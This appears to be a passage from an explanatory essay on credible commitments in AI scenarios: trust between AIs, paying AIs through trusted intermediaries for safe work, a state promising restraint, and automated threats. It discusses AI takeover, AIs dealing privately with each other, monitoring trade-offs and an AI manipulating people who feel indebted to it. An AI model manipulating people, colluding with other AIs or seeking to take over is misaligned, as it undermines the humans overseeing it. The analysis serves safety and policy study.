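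The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* gives reasons to doubt that this would be easy. Modern AIs are as hard to interpret as brains, and separately trained AIs may understand each other less well than people do. A much more powerful arbitrator could judge their honesty, but building and running it might cost more than the deals were worth. Later AIs might redesign themselves to be easier to read. If so, dividing power would protect people best in the early years, before the AIs had learned to make binding agreements.

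Trust could also spread through intermediaries. If AI A can read B because they share components, and B trusts C because they have worked together, A and C can deal through B. This is a reason to use AIs from different developers and limit their private contact. But these measures would also make it harder for rival AIs to settle disputes peacefully, and people could be caught in any fighting that followed.

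### Why should an AI believe people?

While people remain stronger, the AI has the lender's problem. A company might promise to reward an AI for a few years of safe, useful work, but the AI cannot sue if the company refuses to pay. *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* suggests using people whom the AI trusts:

1. The AI names several people it expects to keep their word.
2. The company signs a contract with each of them. They publicly recommend that AIs work for the company, and it must pay them if the AI behaves well and would spend the money acceptably.
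3. Each person promises the AI to spend the payment as it wishes.

If the company cheats, the intermediaries can sue it, but the AI has to trust their personal promises, which no court will enforce. Suppose the reward is worth 100 to the AI, the chance that the company or a court pays is 90 percent, and the chance that the intermediary then keeps his word is also 90 percent. The offer is worth 81 on average. Using several intermediaries makes it less likely that the AI will get nothing, but it does not raise this average.

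A commenter on the proposal objects that the AI cannot tell whether the contract is real, because the company could fake everything the AI sees. The proposal's author agrees that this is a serious problem. An AI that could roam the internet and hold video calls would be harder to deceive but harder to monitor. Like a king above the law, the company is protected by control that also makes its promises hard to believe.

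People have not helped so far, because some have made AIs promises they did not intend to keep. In 2024, ChatGPT sometimes gave more thorough answers if users promised it $2,000, and some of those users never meant to pay. Yudkowsky and Soares think people should not do this, even though they expect a superintelligence to break its own promises.

Another commenter worries that an AI could manipulate prominent people who felt they owed it something. The intermediaries could reduce the danger by withholding payment until people were confident that they could detect and stop dangerous AIs. In any case, the scheme is meant for AIs that could not yet take over.

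### Can a state promise restraint?

A country about to build very powerful AI may also need to reassure other countries. If the United States seemed likely to gain overwhelming power, its rivals might attack first, as in Powell's model. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could credibly promise not to threaten its rivals' survival.

The paper identifies two main difficulties. A penalty that seems large today may be trivial to a country that AI has made vastly richer and stronger. The country's intentions may also change if new leaders take office or power changes the current ones. Public promises are therefore weak. American voters might not punish a leader for breaking his word to a rival, and foreign governments can punish him only if the United States still needs to deal with them.

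But rivals do not have to be certain of American restraint. Suppose that a preventive war would cost a rival 30 and that losing its independence would cost it 100. It thinks there is an 80 percent chance that AI can give any country such power, an 80 percent chance that the United States would get it first, and an 80 percent chance that it would then use it. The expected loss from waiting is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 100 = 51,

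so the rival attacks. If American promises cut the last figure to 40 percent, the expected loss falls to 26 and the rival waits. If it were certain that the United States would gain such power, the same promises would leave an expected loss of 40, and it would still attack. Patell and Guest likewise conclude that restraint is hard to promise credibly when the power is certain, but easier under realistic doubt.

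They also discuss "foreclosure guarantees", which would make such an attack on rivals very difficult or impossible. Their other options include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern AI models' behaviour. The models might then refuse orders to attack, much as O'Keefe's law-following agents would refuse illegal ones. But rivals would have to believe that the training had worked and that nobody would secretly undo it.

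### Believable threats

A device that makes a promise believable can also make a threat believable. A blackmailer who would gain nothing by carrying out his threat can build a machine that will do it automatically. The Soviet Union is thought to have built a system that could launch its nuclear weapons on signals from sensors, with little human involvement. But it told outsiders little about the system, and a device can't deter people who don't know it exists. Automatic systems can also misfire, and unusual weather has caused false alarms that nearly led to nuclear launches.

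The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks elaborate devices may favour cooperation, because both sides usually have to help verify a complicated commitment, and the target of a threat can refuse to help. The AIs that built an arbitrator could also forbid it to certify extortion. Simple machines have neither safeguard. They cannot carry out a complex trade agreement, but they can destroy something on a signal, and the victim can understand that threat without cooperating.
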